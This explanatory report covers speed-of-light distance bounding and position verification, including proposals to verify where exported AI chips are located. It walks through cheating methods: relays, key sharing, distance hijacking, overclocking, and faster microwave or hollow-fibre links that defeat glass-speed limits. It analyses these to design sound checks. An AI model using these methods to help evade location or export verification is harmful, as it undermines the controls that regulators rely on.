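# The speed of light as a basis for proving where devices are and whether they are isolated

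## How a limit on signal speed becomes a security argument

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers have used this limit to check whether a device is nearby, whether it is where its owner claims, and whether two parties could have conferred before they answered. Contactless cards that open doors were an early application. More recently, researchers have proposed the same kind of check for AI chips sold abroad under export controls.

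Suppose a server sends a device a new random number and gets the correct reply 2 milliseconds later. Light covers 600 kilometres in that time. The number had to travel out and the reply back, so whatever computed the reply was at most 300 kilometres away. The server doesn't have to trust the device, its owner or the cables in between, but it needs an accurate clock and a question whose answer nobody could have prepared.

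### From a round-trip time to a distance

The verifier sends an unpredictable message, called the challenge, to the device under examination, called the prover, which may be dishonest. The verifier then times the reply and decides what to believe. The round-trip time, T, is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply.

Put the prover at distance d and write c for the speed of light. The challenge needs at least d/c to arrive. The prover then needs some time to work out the reply; let p be the least it could possibly need. The reply takes at least another d/c to come back. Adding these up gives T ≥ 2d/c + p, and so

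d ≤ c(T − p)/2.

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, use this relation for contactless smartcards, where the useful unit is the nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. With p set to zero, it gives these limits:

| Round-trip time | Farthest the replier can be |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm |
| 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 m |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m |
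| 100 microseconds | 15 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km |

At 50 milliseconds, the limit still includes about a third of the Earth's surface. Beyond about 85 milliseconds, it excludes no place on Earth, because the planet is only about 12,700 kilometres across.

The difficult quantity to determine is p, because it depends on a machine that someone else controls, whereas the verifier measures T itself and c is a constant. Some designs estimate p anyway. In *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025), the verifier accepts any reply that arrives within 2d/c plus an estimate of the prover's computing time, and *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes a similar allowance. In *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026),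 the verifier instead rejects every round trip longer than 2B/c, where B is the greatest permitted distance, which amounts to setting p to zero.

The stricter rule is the right one if the prover may cheat. Suppose that an ordinary device needs 1 millisecond to compute its reply, and that the verifier subtracts this millisecond. A reply after 2 milliseconds then seems to prove that the device is at most 150 kilometres away. But a cheat with hardware that computes the same reply in a hundredth of a millisecond could be almost 300 kilometres away. Each microsecond that the verifier subtracts beyond the actual computing time lets the prover be 150 metres farther away than it appears. Outsiders can exploit this allowance too. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) describes an attacker who overclocks an honest prover's device, running it faster than its designers intended, and uses the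 time saved to cover extra distance.

Setting p to zero makes the verifier's estimate less precise, since an honest prover now looks farther away than it is. This error matters more at short distances. A millisecond of computing is acceptable for a server checking whether a machine is within a few hundred kilometres, but too long for a door lock. Hancke and Kuhn's card needs several milliseconds for its cryptographic calculation, while the application tolerates variations of only tens of nanoseconds, so the card finishes the calculation before the clock starts and only looks up a single bit during the timed part.

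The radio signal can also leave slack in the timing. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a small wireless sensor that sends 38.4 kilobits per second. Each bit takes 26 microseconds to send, and in that time the signal travels 7.8 kilometres. An attacker with special hardware could recognise a bit before it has fully arrived, or decide a bit's value after starting to send it. This could shift the measured distance by several kilometres, even though the sensor's radio has a range of only 300 metres.

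### Seeming farther is easy

A prover can always wait before it replies. Anyone who controls the connection can also add delay. Clulow and colleagues point out that an attacker can block an honest device's radio message and send on a delayed copy. Delay increases T, which loosens the bound but never makes it false. A slow reply may come from a distant device, a nearby device with a bad connection, or a device whose owner wants to hide its location.

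Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence", and their measurements of rented graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) gave both loose and tight limits on location. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik. For another machine, the nearest of many measuring stations got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which at the speed of light puts the machine within 118 kilometres. (Alpay and Alpay give 79 kilometres, assuming the signal went through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed.) These limits also depend on the verifier knowing where each station is. Another station reported a time that would have required the signal to travel faster than light, and Alpay and Alpay discarded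 the result, which they attributed to a wrong entry for the station's position.

Timing can therefore show that a device is near one place, but it can never show directly that the device is far from another. To confirm that a chip is outside a forbidden country, a verifier has to ask for proof that it is close to a permitted place, within a distance too short to reach across the border. If no such proof comes, the verifier has reason to be suspicious but has not shown that the chip is in the forbidden country.

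*Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) describes two ways a dishonest prover can seem nearer than it is: compute the reply faster, or send it before the challenge arrives. When p is zero, computing faster gains nothing. Replying early means guessing, and each independent bit halves the chance of guessing correctly, so 20 bits leave about one chance in a million. *GDB* (2010), a paper on distance bounding in groups, therefore lists random, unpredictable challenges among its security assumptions.

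There remains one other way, which is to have something nearer send the reply.

### What a secret key adds

The formula bounds the distance to whatever sent the correct reply. To conclude that a particular device sent it, the verifier must ask a question that only that device can answer.

A secret key, a long random number stored in the device, makes this possible. In the simplest arrangement, the verifier has a copy of the key. Both sides feed the challenge and the key into the same public function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and the verifier compares the results. With a digital signature, the verifier does not need a copy of the secret key. The device has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. It signs the challenge with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The private key can in principle be computed from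 the public key, so the scheme depends on that computation taking far too long in practice.

The challenge must be new each time. If a server repeated a challenge, an attacker could record the correct reply and replay it from a device near the server, well within the time limit. Hancke and Kuhn's verifier therefore starts each run with a nonce, a string it never reuses for the same purpose.

Keys without timing also fail. A thief can hold one radio device near a door while an accomplice holds another near the cardholder's pocket. The two devices, together called a relay, pass the lock's challenge to the card and the card's reply to the lock. Every cryptographic check succeeds because the genuine card answered. Stefan Brands and David Chaum's timed protocol of 1993, the first of its kind, counters this attack because the detour adds a delay that the relay cannot remove.

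Neither timing nor keys can protect against a prover that gives its key to an accomplice closer to the verifier. Hancke and Kuhn assume that the prover has no such accomplice. Clulow and colleagues leave the case out of their analysis because a malicious prover can always hand its keys to a colluder. This gap is tolerable for a bank card, since few people want to lend a stranger their identity, but much less so when the device's owner is the one with a motive to deceive.

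### Keeping two parties apart

A verifier can also use the speed limit to check that two answers were independent. If two events happen a distance d apart and less than d/c apart in time, no signal can travel between them, so neither can influence the other. Physicists call such events spacelike separated. For two places 300 kilometres apart, d/c is 1 millisecond.

Suppose a verifier has two stations a distance D apart and asks a different question at each at the same moment. If both answers arrive in less than D/c, neither can depend on the question asked at the other station, because information about that question would have needed at least D/c to cross the distance. Police get the same effect by questioning two suspects in separate rooms, but they have to trust that the walls block communication, whereas the verifier relies on the limit on signal speed.

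The verifier does not need to know where the answering parties are. Kent (2005) makes this point in *Secure Classical Bit Commitment using Fixed Capacity Communication Channels* about a protocol for the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Each side can check, from its own clocks and the arrival times at its own sites, that particular messages were independent. The protocol also allows each laboratory to be up to a distance δ from its agreed point. Each exchange gets a time window longer than 4δ/c. This window is long enough for a round trip between neighbouring laboratories but much shorter than the time light needs to travel between the two sites.

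Even on opposite sides of the Earth, two parties are isolated from each other for only about 42 milliseconds at a time. They may also have agreed on a plan or shared a long list of random numbers beforehand, and can still use these while isolated. A protocol that relies on separation therefore has to ask questions for which no plan made in advance is good enough.

### Four strengths of guarantee

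The security of each of these methods depends on what an adversary would need to defeat it. Kent calls a protocol unconditionally secure if the laws of physics prevent cheating, whatever technology or computing power the cheat has. The parties must still trust their own laboratories and clocks and know where they are, because a tampered clock would invalidate the conclusion without violating relativity. Under these assumptions, the distance bound with p set to zero is unconditional.

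Signatures offer only computational security, which lasts as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem fast enough. Two results in late 2026 cast doubt on assumptions of this type. In October, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially in the worst case, turned out to be false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A result about worst cases does not by itself let anyone forge a signature. Closer to practice, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the result.

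On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the alarm, according to Zvi (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Otto (2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*) concludes that being able to change algorithms quickly now matters more than confidence in any one algorithm.

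Such a breakthrough would do less damage to a timed check than to an encrypted file. Sabin reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. By contrast, nobody can now forge a reply that was due within 2 milliseconds last year. If a signature scheme did fail, the distance bound would still hold for whatever replied, but the verifier would no longer know which device that was.

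Bounded-resource security assumes a limit on something other than computing time, such as the adversary's memory. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that no protocol can securely verify a device's position in the standard model, which has no such limit. It then constructs protocols that can, provided adversaries can retrieve only a bounded amount of information. How much protection these protocols give in practice depends on how the assumed limit compares with what a real adversary can buy.

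The weakest guarantee is that cheating costs more than most people would pay. Chips that keep their keys in hardware offer only this guarantee, because an adversary with physical access can potentially extract the keys, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers a similar guarantee. It says that timed replies together with a central register of chips would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries short of a state. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a check adversaries can evade is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This kind of guarantee depends on adversaries' budgets, so it needs evidence about what they can spend.

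A single timed reply can involve several of these strengths at once. In the server example, physics puts the replier within 300 kilometres because the reply took 2 milliseconds. The evidence that the replier held the right key depends on a hard mathematical problem, and the assumption that the key was still inside the right device may depend only on the price of the laboratory needed to extract it. The questions for each method are therefore which of the four strengths applies to its whole conclusion, and what an adversary would need to defeat it without outrunning light.

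## How firmly the speed limit holds

Distance bounds and isolation by separation both fail if anything that carries information can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Physicists know of several things that move faster than light, and of correlations between distant measurements that no signal could have arranged in time, but none of these carries a message. The separate assumption that long-distance signals travel no faster than light in glass does fail, because an adversary can rent a faster link.

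### What relativity forbids

The events that light, or anything slower, can reach from a given place and moment make up its future light cone. Under special relativity, information cannot be sent to any event outside the cone. If a signal outran light for one observer, some other observer in steady motion would see it arrive before it left. A reply sent by the same means could then reach the sender before the original message went out.

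The rule allows faster-than-light motion that carries no information. If someone on Earth swings a laser across the face of the Moon at one radian (57 degrees) per second, the spot moves at about 384,000 kilometres per second, well above c. But all the light in the spot comes from Earth, and nothing done to the light at one edge of the Moon affects the light on its way to the other edge. A person at the first edge therefore cannot use the spot to send a message to someone at the second.

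Light in a material also has more than one speed. The crests of the wave move at the phase velocity, ω/k, where ω is the frequency and k measures how tightly the crests are packed. The peak of a smooth pulse moves at the group velocity, dω/dk. Either can exceed c. In 2000 Lijun Wang and colleagues in Princeton sent a pulse through 6 centimetres of caesium gas, and its peak came out 62 nanoseconds sooner than it would have through the same length of vacuum, which means it left the gas before it had entered.

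Arnold Sommerfeld and Léon Brillouin had worked out by 1914 why this does not help a sender. The peak of a smooth pulse is predictable from its leading slope, so it brings no news. News needs an abrupt change, and they therefore studied a wave that is exactly zero until a switch turns it on. At depth x in the material and time t, the wave is

E(x,t) = ∫ Ẽ(ω) exp[−iω(t − n(ω)x/c)] dω,

where Ẽ(ω) is the strength of each frequency and n(ω) is the refractive index, the factor by which the material divides the phase velocity. At very high frequencies the electrons in the material are too sluggish to respond, so n approaches 1, its value in a vacuum. A material also cannot respond before the light gets to it. Together these two facts make the integral exactly zero whenever t is less than x/c. The front of the wave travels at c, and nothing arrives ahead of it.

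In 2003 Michael Stenner and colleagues tested whether information can travel faster than c, using pulses that switched abruptly between two shapes. The peaks ran faster than c, but a detector needed slightly longer to tell the shapes apart than when the pulses crossed a vacuum. A cheat could exploit a fast peak only if the verifier timed the peak of a long, smooth pulse instead of the moment its content became unpredictable. Slow radio bits leave a cheat the same kind of timing margin, which shorter pulses reduce.

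### Entangled particles carry no message

Entanglement looks like a more promising loophole. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are. The ordinary explanation would be that the particles left their common source with properties that already determined those results, and John Bell showed in 1964 how to test this.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, use a standard version of the test. Two boxes, A and B, each receive a random bit and must each output +1 or −1 before light could bring news of the other box's bit. Write ⟨xy⟩ for the average product of the two outputs, with the two input bits as a subscript. The score is

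S = ⟨xy⟩₀₀ + ⟨xy⟩₀₁ + ⟨xy⟩₁₀ − ⟨xy⟩₁₁.

If the boxes follow a plan, A outputs x₀ or x₁ depending on its bit, and B outputs y₀ or y₁ depending on its own, where each value is 1 or −1. Then S = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁). One bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so S is 2 or −2. Choosing among plans at random only averages these values, so it can't raise S above 2. Boxes that share entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. In a game where the outputs should differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise, the best plan wins 75% of rounds, and boxes that share entangled particles can win about 85%.

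Three teams ran the test in 2015 with the two sides properly isolated. Hensen and colleagues used electron spins in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart in Delft, a distance light takes 4.27 microseconds to cross. Drawing a random bit and setting up the measurement took up to 480 nanoseconds and reading the spin took 3.7 microseconds, which left a margin of 90 nanoseconds. In 245 trials over 220 hours, they found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. A theory without entanglement would produce a result at least that strong about 4% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

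Two experiments with photons supplied the statistical evidence. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015) describe the first in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*. It spanned only 58 metres in the basement of the Hofburg palace in Vienna. The random number generators took about 26 nanoseconds to choose each setting, and the margin between that choice and the distant measurement was about 4 nanoseconds. The researchers calculated that the probability of their result without entanglement was no more than 3.74 × 10⁻³¹, and remarked that with a probability so low, ordinary experimental error is a bigger worry than chance.

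The third test took place in Boulder, Colorado, with the two sides 184.9 metres apart, according to *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026). *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports that each trial had 15 laser pulses that could have produced a photon pair, but only pulses 2 to 11 met every timing condition. For the first pulse, one side finished choosing its setting too late. For the last four, information about the other side's setting could have arrived before the measurement ended. The smallest p-value, after allowing for slightly predictable settings, was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.

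These results rule out the matching instructions only if the settings were unpredictable. Shalm and colleagues concede that nobody can prove they were without further assumptions, since any two random number generators share a common past. A verifier who sends random challenges must similarly assume that the challenges are unpredictable.

The correlations still give neither side a way to send a message. Take two photons in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where 0 stands for horizontal polarisation and 1 for vertical. Side A measures with a polariser at angle α, and side B with one at angle β. Quantum theory gives these probabilities for the cases in which B's photon passes:

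- A's photon also passes: ½cos²(α − β)
- A's polariser blocks its photon: ½sin²(α − β)

B cannot see which of the two cases occurred, so B observes their sum. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the sum is ½ whatever angle A chose. If A measures nothing, B's photon still passes half the time. Turning A's polariser changes how often the two results agree, but A and B can discover this only by comparing their records, which have to travel by ordinary means.

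The general version is called the no-communication theorem. For any shared state ρ, the probability of B's result b is the sum over A's possible results a of tr[ρ(Aₐ ⊗ B_b)], where Aₐ and B_b are the operators for the two results. A's operators add up to the identity I for any measurement A chooses, so the sum is tr[ρ(I ⊗ B_b)], which does not depend on A's choice. Because the proof assumes that A's equipment acts only on A's particle, it shows that quantum mechanics is consistent with the speed limit but is not independent evidence for the limit.

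Cryptographers can also assume no signalling without relying on quantum theory. In *Device-Independent Relativistic Quantum Bit Commitment*, Adlam and Kent (2015) assume that, for any number of devices in separate secure laboratories, the statistics of any group's outputs depend only on that group's inputs, so p(X_J | A₁, …, A_N) = p(X_J | A_J) for every group J. Either spacelike separation or laboratory walls that block all communication would ensure this. Adlam and Kent's security proofs use only this principle, so they would still hold if quantum mechanics turned out to be wrong, provided that its successor also forbids signalling.

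Not every successor to quantum mechanics would preserve the speed limit on signals. Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become. In 1990 Nicolas Gisin showed that without this property, signals could travel faster than light. Suppose A and B share entangled particles. If A measures horizontal against vertical, B is left with an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩. If A measures the two diagonal directions instead, B gets an even mixture of the diagonal states. B cannot distinguish these mixtures using any linear process. But if a nonlinear process left |0⟩ and |1⟩ alone and shifted both diagonal states towards |0⟩, B would count more zeros than ones only when A had measured the diagonals. A could then signal instantly by choosing what to measure.

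Joseph Polchinski replied in 1991 that a nonlinear theory can avoid faster-than-light signalling if its laws take a restricted form. The more practical obstacle to such signalling is that nobody has found any nonlinearity to exploit. John Bollinger and colleagues looked for it in trapped beryllium ions in 1989 and found none.

### The search for something faster

Special relativity requires the laws of physics, including the value of c, to be the same for every observer moving at constant velocity, a property called Lorentz invariance. Some theories of quantum gravity predict tiny departures from it that grow with energy. In the simplest case, a photon of energy E would travel at c(1 ± E/E₁), where E₁ is an unknown and enormous energy. Astronomers look for the effect in light that has travelled for so long that photons of different energies could have drifted apart.

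The best opportunity so far was the brightest gamma-ray burst on record, in October 2022. Its light had travelled for about two billion years when it reached a mountain observatory in China. In *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 64,000 of the burst's photons, with energies of 0.2 to 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV). One TeV is roughly a trillion times the energy of an infrared photon in an optical fibre. The more energetic photons did not arrive detectably earlier or later than the rest. For faster-than-light effects, this puts E₁ above 1.1 × 10²⁰ gigaelectronvolts. At that limit, a 1 TeV photon would have arrived about half a second early after two billion years.

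Over 300 kilometres, the same photon would gain less than the width of an atom, and the infrared photon would gain about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ metres, roughly a billionth of the width of a proton. So even if the effect exists and is just too small for this measurement to detect, it could not help anyone hide that a chip had been moved across a border.

A second line of evidence is less direct but sets a stricter limit. In many theories, photons travelling faster than light's normal speed would decay on the way. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2026) reports photons of up to 3.7 petaelectronvolts (3,700 TeV) from a binary star about 29,000 light years away. The spectrum shows no cutoff below 3.05 petaelectronvolts, which puts the limit on E₁ for faster-than-light photons more than 100,000 times higher than the burst did. This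 result depends heavily on only two photons at the top of the energy range, and on the assumption that faster-than-light photons decay.

Comparing the speeds of different photons would not reveal another kind of signal that travels faster than all of them. Gravitational waves don't seem to be such a signal. In August 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from a collision of two neutron stars reached Earth 1.7 seconds apart after travelling for about 130 million years, so their speeds agree to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

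The evidence for neutrinos is slightly less clear. Lamoureux, Carmona and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts using IceCube High-Energy Starting Events*, compared 12 years of neutrino detections with 746 gamma-ray bursts and found weak evidence that a neutrino's speed depends on its energy. Coincidence alone would produce evidence at least this strong about 3% of the time, whereas particle physicists usually require a probability nearer one in three million before they announce a discovery. *Superluminal constraints from ultra-high-energy neutrino events* (2025) uses the survival of a single neutrino of extreme energy to argue that any lead neutrinos gain over light must be less than a second, even over astronomical distances.

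The best-known false alarm also involved neutrinos. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had reached a detector 730 kilometres away in Italy 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Five months later the team had found two possible faults in its timing, one involving an oscillator that supplied time stamps (*CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, Physics Today, 2012). Correcting one would make the anomaly larger, and correcting the other would make it smaller. Strassler (2012), a physicist who blogged about the affair, reported that the main cause was a fibre-optic cable.

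By June 2012, four experiments at the Italian site, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012). The corrected analysis in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) found that neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, but the statistical and systematic uncertainties were each 7 to 8 nanoseconds, so the result is consistent with no early arrival.

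Even the original anomaly, if real, would have helped an adversary very little, because it amounted to only one part in 40,000, or 7.5 metres in 300 kilometres. Neutrinos are also impractical for answering a challenge quickly, because they hardly interact with anything. Adam and colleagues had to fire about 10²⁰ protons at a target over three years to record 15,223 usable events. Neutrinos do have an advantage over cables in that they go straight through the Earth, but the distance bound already allows for this if the verifier measures distance in a straight line rather than along the surface.

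OPERA gives more reason to doubt instruments than relativity. The team had surveyed the 730-kilometre distance to within 20 centimetres and installed atomic clocks at both ends, but a bad cable still gave it a wrong result. If a similar fault made a verifier's round-trip times 60 nanoseconds too short, every distance limit would be 9 metres too small, enough to make a door lock that relies on it insecure. However, a round trip needs only one clock, whereas OPERA had to synchronise two.

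### Shortcuts through curved spacetime

Special relativity assumes flat spacetime, but gravity curves it. Kent (2002), in *Secure Classical Bit Commitment over Finite Channels*, notes that the flat approximation is good enough for any protocol on or near the Earth if the timing rules allow for a small error. The Earth's gravity changes clock rates and light travel times by about one part in a billion, equivalent to a distance error of a fraction of a millimetre over 300 kilometres.

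Some solutions of general relativity would let a traveller arrive before light taking the ordinary route, without overtaking any light ray locally. In 1988 Michael Morris and Kip Thorne described a wormhole that a traveller could cross as a shorter route. In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of spacetime that moves the space around a traveller, carrying them along faster than light moves outside it. Either would break a distance bound, because the bound depends on no route being shorter than the distance on the map.

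Both also need negative energy density, in amounts and arrangements that nobody knows how to produce. Kent writes that nothing in science is beyond question, but that only a scientific revolution would show his protocols to be insecure on these grounds. An adversary cannot plan on such a revolution, so a faster cable is the more realistic threat.

### Light in glass is slower

In standard optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of c. IAPS describes this as the usual basis for turning internet delays into distances. It works well in ordinary conditions, since most long-distance traffic does run through glass, and detours and routers only slow it further. But it is a fact about glass, and other links are faster:

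- **Hollow-core fibre** guides light through an air-filled or evacuated channel, at about 99.7% of c. High losses long kept it to short routes. In 2025 researchers from the University of Southampton and Microsoft reported losses below 0.1 decibels per kilometre, which is better than ordinary glass.
- **Microwave links** pass radio signals from tower to tower through the air, at within about 0.03% of c. Trading firms have used them between Chicago and New Jersey for more than a decade to save a few milliseconds.
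- **Satellite laser links** run through a vacuum at c itself, though the signal must first go up and then come down again. The Starlink network uses them between satellites about 550 kilometres high.

Suppose a chip is 2,000 kilometres from the verifier, and its owner wants it to look closer. Assume straight routes and an instant reply. The table shows the largest distance the verifier would consider possible, first if it assumes signals travel at 200,000 kilometres per second, and then if it assumes they travel at c.

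| Link to the chip | Round-trip time | Limit using glass speed | Limit using c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fibre | 20.0 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| Hollow-core fibre | 13.4 ms | 1,340 km | 2,010 km |
| Microwave | 13.3 ms | 1,330 km | 2,000 km |
| Satellite, best case | 15.7 ms | 1,570 km | 2,360 km |

The limit based on c holds for every link, but the glass-based limit holds only for standard fibre and is wrong by up to 670 kilometres for the others. The satellite row assumes a satellite near the midpoint of the route, which makes the path about 2,360 kilometres long.

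Suppose a border is 1,500 kilometres from the verifier and the chip is 500 kilometres beyond it. If the verifier assumes that signals travel no faster than light in glass, it accepts any reply within 15 milliseconds, and the chip can pass the test with more than a millisecond to spare by replying over a microwave link. If the verifier uses c instead, the limit is 10 milliseconds, which no link can meet from 2,000 kilometres away.

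Leased "dark" fibre, which IAPS discusses as a way to cheat, is a milder threat. It is spare cable that a customer can use privately, avoiding the congestion and detours of the public internet. It can therefore beat a limit based on typical internet delays, but not one based on the full speed of light in glass, because the fibre is itself glass.

The stricter rule fails some honest owners. In the border example, a chip on standard fibre passes the 10-millisecond test only if it is within 1,000 kilometres of the verifier, although the border is 1,500 kilometres away. Real routes are not straight, which reduces that range further. From some trials with real delays, IAPS suspects that a rule based on c would often fail to clear nearby devices, perhaps more than half the time.

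A verifier can recover much of this loss by moving closer. An honest chip on a straight glass fibre appears 50% farther away than it is, which adds 1,000 kilometres to a distance of 2,000 but only 50 to a distance of 100. By using a nearby server, the verifier can therefore set a tight limit without assuming anything about the owner's cable.

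## Distance bounding: what one timed exchange proves

At short range, the prover's computing time matters more than slow cables, because each microsecond the verifier cannot account for adds 150 metres to the distance bound. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, avoided this problem by timing an exchange of single bits and having the prover sign only after the timing ended.

### The Brands–Chaum protocol

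Write a ⊕ b for the bit that is 0 when a and b are equal and 1 when they differ. The version of the protocol that guards against a dishonest prover runs as follows:

1. The prover picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. This can be a cryptographic hash of the bits together with some random padding. The hash hides the bits, but the prover cannot later find different bits that fit it.
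2. The verifier sends a random challenge bit α₁ and starts its clock. The prover immediately returns β₁ = α₁ ⊕ m₁, and the verifier stops the clock. They do this n times, with a new random challenge each time.
3. With the clock off, the prover reveals m₁ to mₙ and signs the whole list of challenges and replies. The verifier checks the signature, checks the replies against the commitment, and works out the distance limit from the round-trip times.

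Suppose the prover is dishonest and too far away. To seem near, it has to send each reply before the challenge reaches it. The commitment has already fixed m, so the right reply is m if the challenge is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1. Whatever the prover sends is right half the time. The challenges are independent, so its chance of passing all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. Without the commitment, the prover could send anything early, wait for the challenge, and then claim whichever m made the reply correct.

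An outsider standing next to the verifier while the honest prover is far away does no better. The outsider can guess each reply, which again works half the time. Or it can send the prover made-up challenges early, work out every m from the replies, and then answer the verifier correctly in every round. But the prover signs the challenges it received, so the signature passes only if every made-up challenge matches the verifier's. The probability of that is again (1/2)ⁿ, or 1 in 1,048,576 for n = 20.

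### A cheaper protocol with worse odds

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for cheap cards that cannot make signatures. The card and the reader share a key. The reader sends a nonce, and both sides use it and the key to compute two rows of n bits. In each timed round, the reader sends a challenge bit that selects a row. The card returns the next bit of that row and erases the corresponding bit of the other. The protocol does not end with a signature, because the timed bits come from the key.

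This gives an outsider near the reader better odds. The outsider sends the card a guessed challenge before the reader sends the real one. Half the time the guess is right, and the outsider gets the correct bit. Otherwise the card has erased the bit the outsider needs, and a blind guess is right half the time. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 per round, and (3/4)ⁿ over n rounds. For n = 20, the outsider succeeds about once in 315 attempts, compared with about once in a million against Brands and Chaum's protocol. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 49 rounds to match 20 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

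The outsider must also have only one chance to question the card, because running it twice with the same nonce and opposite challenges would reveal both rows. Hancke and Kuhn propose that the card either add its own nonce or refuse to run at twice its normal speed, so that there is no time for a second run.

A dishonest card that replies early also succeeds in 3/4 of rounds. It knows both rows, which agree in about half the positions, and it has to guess in the other half. This calculation assumes that the two rows are unrelated, which the usual definition of a pseudorandom function does not guarantee. The definition requires only that the output look random to someone without the key, and the dishonest card has the key. *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* (Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade, 2015) describes a function that meets the definition but produces two identical rows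 whenever the card's nonce equals a secret value. A card that sends that nonce can answer every round before the challenge arrives, and always passes. Nothing suggests that ordinary hash functions contain such a trapdoor, but a proof that assumes only pseudorandomness does not exclude one.

### Four kinds of cheating

Yvo Desmedt described mafia fraud and terrorist fraud in 1988, before any protocol could stop either. Brands and Chaum added distance fraud. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues named the fourth kind, distance hijacking, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (2012), when they found that protocol designers had overlooked it.

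| Fraud | Who cheats | Who is near the verifier | Premise under attack | Can timing alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | The prover, alone | Nobody who takes part | Nobody can reply before receiving the challenge | Yes, if challenges are unpredictable and the prover cannot change its answers afterwards |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider; the prover is honest | The outsider | The key's holder replies directly | No, the right reply must also depend on a key |
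| Terrorist fraud | The prover and a willing accomplice | The accomplice | The prover keeps its secrets to itself | No |
| Distance hijacking | The prover, using an honest device that is unaware of it | The honest device | The device that replied in time is the one that signed | No, the timed replies must be tied to an identity |

Brelurut and colleagues give everyday examples. A convict whose electronic bracelet falsely reports that he is at home commits distance fraud. In mafia fraud, a thief at the front of a queue relays the payment terminal's signal to the card of someone at the back, who then pays for the thief's shopping. Someone might use terrorist fraud to let a friend open his locker once but never again. Distance hijacking could supply a false alibi.

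Cremers and colleagues sort every attack that makes a distant prover look near into four groups, according to whether the prover is honest, whether a dishonest prover acts alone, and, if it doesn't, whether anyone else involved is honest. "The prover" means whoever holds the key, because a verifier can recognise the prover only by its key. So if the prover gives a copy of its key to someone nearby, the verifier's conclusion that the prover is near counts as correct under this classification.

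### Borrowing a neighbour's distance

In the hijacking attack on Brands and Chaum's protocol, an honest device near the verifier sends its commitment and completes the timed rounds. A distant attacker listens until the last message, jams it, uses its own key to sign the same list of challenges and replies, and sends the result to the verifier. The replies match the commitment and arrived in time, and the signature is valid, so the verifier concludes that the attacker is nearby.

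Cremers and colleagues imagine a secure building whose computer accepts wireless logins only from inside. A thief in a van in the car park has a stolen smartcard and a powerful antenna. The thief has no accomplice indoors, so the designers may reasonably have ignored terrorist fraud and chosen Brands and Chaum's protocol, which stops the other two older frauds. The thief still gets in by hijacking an employee's login without the employee noticing. A protocol with a defence against terrorist fraud might not help either, because that defence works by penalising a prover for sharing its key, and the thief doesn't share the key and wouldn't mind losing it.

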